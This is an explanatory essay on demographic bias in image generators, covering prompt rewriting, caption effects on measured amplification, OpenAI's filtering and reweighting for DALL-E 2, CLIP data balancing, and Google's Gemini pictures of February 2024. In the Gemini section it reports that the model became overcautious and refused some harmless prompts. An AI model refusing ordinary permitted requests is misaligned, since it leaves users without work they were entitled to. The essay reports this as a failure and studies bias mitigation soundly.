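An audit of a commercial product doesn't necessarily reveal what its model learned from training pictures, because the company may rewrite prompts before the model receives them. If a user types "a firefighter" and the software changes it to "a female firefighter", the picture will show a woman whatever the model's default is. The AI Incident Database lists a 2022 *New Scientist* report that DALL-E 2 was adding "black" or "female" to some prompts. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) found that DALL-E drew more women than men and suggested that OpenAI's rewriting of prompts may be the reason.

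Such instructions easily overshoot. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compares ordinary prompts with prompts that ask for more diverse people, using ten pictures for each combination of model, job and prompt. With the diversity prompts, women rose from 0% to 100% of Grok-2's chief executives and software engineers, and white people fell from 100% to 0% of Imagen 4's chief executives. But in FLUX.1, an open model, women fell from 56% to 33% of chief executives. Ten pictures are too few for precise estimates, but a change from none to all is unlikely to be due to chance.

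### How the models portray people

Showing men and women in equal numbers wouldn't make their portrayals equal. *Strike a POSE* (2026) compares how four open generators pose men and women in the same job, and finds that they show men actually working more often than women. Its correction, applied while the model generates an image, narrows this gap without retraining. But it does so partly by showing fewer men at work, which doesn't improve how women are shown, and it changes the apparent skin tone in about half of the pairs of pictures.

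Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, measured attractiveness in 51,300 faces that 27 generators made without being prompted about looks. They mainly used two programs trained to predict people's ratings. Both gave white faces higher average scores than Black ones in every generator. The programs themselves might be biased towards white faces, so the researchers also ran them on photographs of real people. With one program, the gap between white and Black people was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures, so the generators had apparently widened it.

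Curation may contribute to this. Developers often select training pictures with programs that score how beautiful an image is. Alvero and colleagues cite a 2026 audit in which such a program rated pictures of some groups above others. They can't identify the cause from their own study, because releases of a model differ in data, tuning and design all at once.

Such pictures may also affect people who never use a generator. In an experiment with 570 American adults, some participants saw job applications with attractive AI-generated faces and others saw ordinary photographs. Everyone also judged the same 12 real candidates. Those who saw the generated faces would have interviewed 72.5% of these candidates, and the others 77.4%. The researchers picked the generated faces for their looks, so typical output would probably have a smaller effect.

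### Captions that mention gender when it is unusual

Image generators often appear to exaggerate the skew in their training pictures, but much of this comes from how people write captions. Seshadri and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose training pictures are public. For each of 62 occupations, they estimated women's share of the training pictures with that job in the caption, *T*, and of the generated pictures, *G*. They calculated

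amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

which is how much further the output is from an even split than the training pictures are. The average for version 1.4 was 12.57 percentage points.

They then noticed that captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, much as writers say "male nurse". Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Suppose that a training set has 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 200 of them women. At those rates, the captions divide up as follows:

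| Caption | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the gender, as in "female mechanic" | 136 | 240 | 36% |
| Doesn't state it | 64 | 560 | 10% |
| All captions | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The prompt "a photo of a mechanic" resembles the captions in the second row. If 10% of the resulting pictures show women, the model has matched the share of women in the training pictures with those captions, but the formula compares 10% with 20% and gives an amplification of 10 points.

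When Seshadri's group left out captions that stated a gender, average amplification fell from 12.57 points to 8.66. It fell to 4.35 when they also chose the captions most similar to their prompts, and to 0.68 when they used the training captions themselves as prompts. The last figure understates amplification because many of those captions specified which gender to draw. For captions that didn't, amplification was 2.05 points. Most, but not all, of the original 12.57 points therefore came from the mismatch between captions and prompts.

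Suppose a developer tries to balance the example training set by adding 600 pictures captioned "female mechanic". The set now has 800 women and 800 men, but women are still only 10% of the pictures with plain captions, so a request for "a mechanic" may produce nearly as many men as before. Adding 496 pictures of women captioned "a mechanic" would give 560 plain captions each for women and men. The developer could also delete the gender from some existing captions, but deleting it from all of them would make it harder for the model to draw a female mechanic on request. Seshadri and colleagues recommend rewriting captions to resemble real prompts, but they didn't retrain a model to test this.

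The caption effect doesn't make the output acceptable, because someone who asks for a mechanic still gets a man nine times out of ten, whether or not the model has amplified the skew in its training data. Gupta and Brown use "amplification" to mean the gap between the pictures and the US workforce. That gap is a fair measure of how unrealistic the pictures are, but it can't be used to tell whether the skew came from the model or its data.

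### How a filter removed women from DALL-E 2's data

OpenAI found in 2022 that filtering violent and sexual pictures out of an image generator's training data had made the generator more biased. According to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company trained classifiers to filter hundreds of millions of captioned images. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of those pictures were acceptable, because OpenAI had set the classifiers to catch nearly everything objectionable, even if that meant many mistakes.

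To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier model called GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data drew more men than women, while the other drew men almost exclusively. Filtering had also cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested two reasons: the original data showed women in more sexualised contexts, and the classifiers themselves might be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* repeats both reasons for the next model.

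If the two words had been equally common, these cuts would have lowered the share of "woman" from 50% to about 48%. That drop seems too small to explain the change in the pictures of chief executives, so the filter may have removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from others.

OpenAI's remedy was to reweight the pictures that remained. To set the weights, it trained another classifier on equal samples of filtered and unfiltered data to guess which set a picture came from. The weight of each picture is

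P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Pictures that resemble the deleted ones therefore count for more. OpenAI used a weak classifier because a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of broad categories such as pictures of women.

The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* also reports that, with the weights applied, "woman" was only about 1% less frequent than in the original data and "man" about 1% more frequent. After further training with the weights, GLIDE's pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered version, but OpenAI didn't publish the share of women in them.

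The method's big advantage over most balancing is that nobody has to label anyone's gender or race. But it aims to match the unfiltered data, so at best it restores the original surplus of male chief executives. It might also strengthen a stereotype. If the filter mostly deleted sexualised pictures of women, the surviving pictures most like them would get the largest weights. Nobody can tell from word counts whether this happened.

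### Balancing pictures and captions

Alabdulmohsin's team at Google DeepMind tried to remove bias that was already in the data. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with captions and doesn't draw anything. Their results are relevant to image generators because Stable Diffusion uses part of a CLIP model to interpret prompts. They separated two kinds of bias:

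- Representation bias is the gap between a group's share and its target. If men are 80% of the people and the target is 50%, it is 30 points.
- Association bias is the difference in how often something goes with each group. If 6% of the pictures of men and 2% of those of women show engineers, it is 4 points.

The algorithm gives each training example a probability of staying in the dataset, chosen so that men and women reach the target shares and gender no longer correlates with occupation. This removed about 10% of the examples. A second version also removed correlations between gender and related things such as computers and briefcases. Even if pilots aren't linked with men in the training data, a model might still link the two if machines appear more often with men, because cockpits are full of machines.

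Balancing the training data reduced both kinds of bias, but timing affected them differently. Representation bias depended mostly on the data used last, even if only for the final 10% of training, so fine-tuning on balanced data worked well. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. Similarly, post-training the text models raised the number of women in their stories much more easily than it made carpenters as likely as artists to be women. Breaking the extra links to computers and briefcases reduced representation bias but increased association bias, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

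The balanced models were more accurate at classifying pictures but less accurate at matching them with captions. Balancing had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of people, who rarely appear in the classification tests but are in over 40% of the pictures in one of the matching tests. The loss disappeared when Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used a newer design, SigLIP, and first discarded pictures whose captions fitted badly. The table shows the gender gap for the occupation where it was largest. The gap is how much more often the model picked one gender than the other when choosing whether a man or a woman held the job.

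| Test of SigLIP | Unbalanced data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gender gap, FairFace photographs | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Largest gender gap, UTKFace photographs | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Largest gender gap, MIAP photographs | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| Correct classifications, ImageNet | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Correct caption among the top five, COCO | 86.0% | 87.1% |

Balancing the data did not reduce accuracy here, but it removed only 12% to 28% of the largest gaps. Alabdulmohsin's group conclude that balanced data alone isn't enough, and recommend using it from the start of training along with other methods. No one has tested whether a generator trained on the same balanced data would produce fairer pictures.

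### The Gemini pictures of February 2024

Google made the best-known failed attempt to diversify generated pictures, and it didn't involve curated pretraining data. In February 2024 Google let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people, using its Imagen 2 model. Within weeks users were sharing historically false results, such as Black and Asian Nazi soldiers and Native Americans dressed as Vikings, and Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

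Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning failed to make an exception for requests that clearly shouldn't produce a range, and the model became so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan didn't say whether the tuning meant further training, added instructions or both. Michigan Public (2024) carried an NPR report that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the responses had "shown bias" and promised structural changes and better testing.

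Critics said Gemini was biased against white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described its pictures as often downplaying or ignoring them, and President Trump later used the episode as an example in his order on "woke AI". Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some blamed a pro-diversity bias in Google's culture, while others saw a sincere but clumsy attempt to show variety. Nover warned companies against overcorrecting but still wanted them to collect better training data and make their pictures less stereotypical.

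The episode is weak evidence against showing a variety of football players by default, because the error was applying one rule to every request. Curating the training data could lead to the same error. An algorithm that removed every correlation between gender and occupation would also weaken the link between popes and men, unless the developer exempted captions about history and other cases where the facts are fixed.

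Google's later model errs in the opposite direction. In an early 2026 audit, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image generated 1,600 people from neutral prompts, and DeepFace classified 95.9% of them as white. The audit can't show whether Google had abandoned its earlier tuning.
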